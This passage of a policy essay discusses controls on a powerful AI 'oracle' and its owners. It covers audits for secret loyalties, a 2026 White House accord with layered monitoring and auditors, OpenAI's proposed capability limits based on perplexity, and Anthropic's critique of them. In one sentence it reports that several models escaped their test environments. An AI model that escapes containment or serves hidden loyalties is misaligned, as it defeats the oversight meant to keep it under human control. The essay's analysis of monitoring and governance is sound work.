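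Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties, one of its three risk factors for coups, to catch a model that refuses everybody except one person. It also says AI projects should write and enforce rules against misuse, and share their best systems with several independent groups. Shared access is probably the most useful of these for an oracle, because a parliament or a court with its own access could ask the oracle what the owners could do with theirs.

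### The White House accord

The most prominent current agreement on controlling advanced AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

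- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyber, biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties.

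These controls concern how models behave. The White House wants them to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is sensible after a year in which several models got out of their test environments, and it is directly relevant to whether the owners control their systems.

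The four layers of control hardly address what the owners do with the system. Suppose a chief executive privately asks a model which members of a regulator's board would be easiest to win over, and the model answers accurately without leaving its computer. Every control has worked. The company's board committee could decide to read internal questions, and an auditor might come across them, but none of the four layers requires anyone to check them.

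### Limits on how capable models may become

OpenAI's November proposal goes further in one respect, because it would limit what the companies build. Altman and Brockman want the leading laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The two say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

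They suggest measuring ability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text before its later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for this measure and published the company's own scores, although competitors can see from them where OpenAI stands. Scores are usually given as the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, and a lower loss is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the average uncertainty fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely continuations to about 2.1.

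In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of a shared measure and published Anthropic's figures in return. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Companies that could not lower their loss would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare the losses directly.

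In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared freely downloadable reasoning models and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

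A limit on the oracle's ability would indirectly protect the public from its owners, since a less capable oracle gives the owners less of an advantage. It would also reduce what customers could do with the oracle, so it is one of the few measures that help against both dangers. But everyone would lose the cures and discoveries that a more capable oracle might have found. The owners could also still ask whatever they liked below the limit, because a measure of ability such as perplexity is not affected by the questions they ask in private.

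Kaplan's reply also raises the possibility of outside evaluators who work inside the companies. They come closer to a check on private questions than anything else in these proposals, because they could notice how the leaders were using a model. But evaluators brought in to test the model would also need the right to read what its owners had asked, and a way to report it that the owners could not block.
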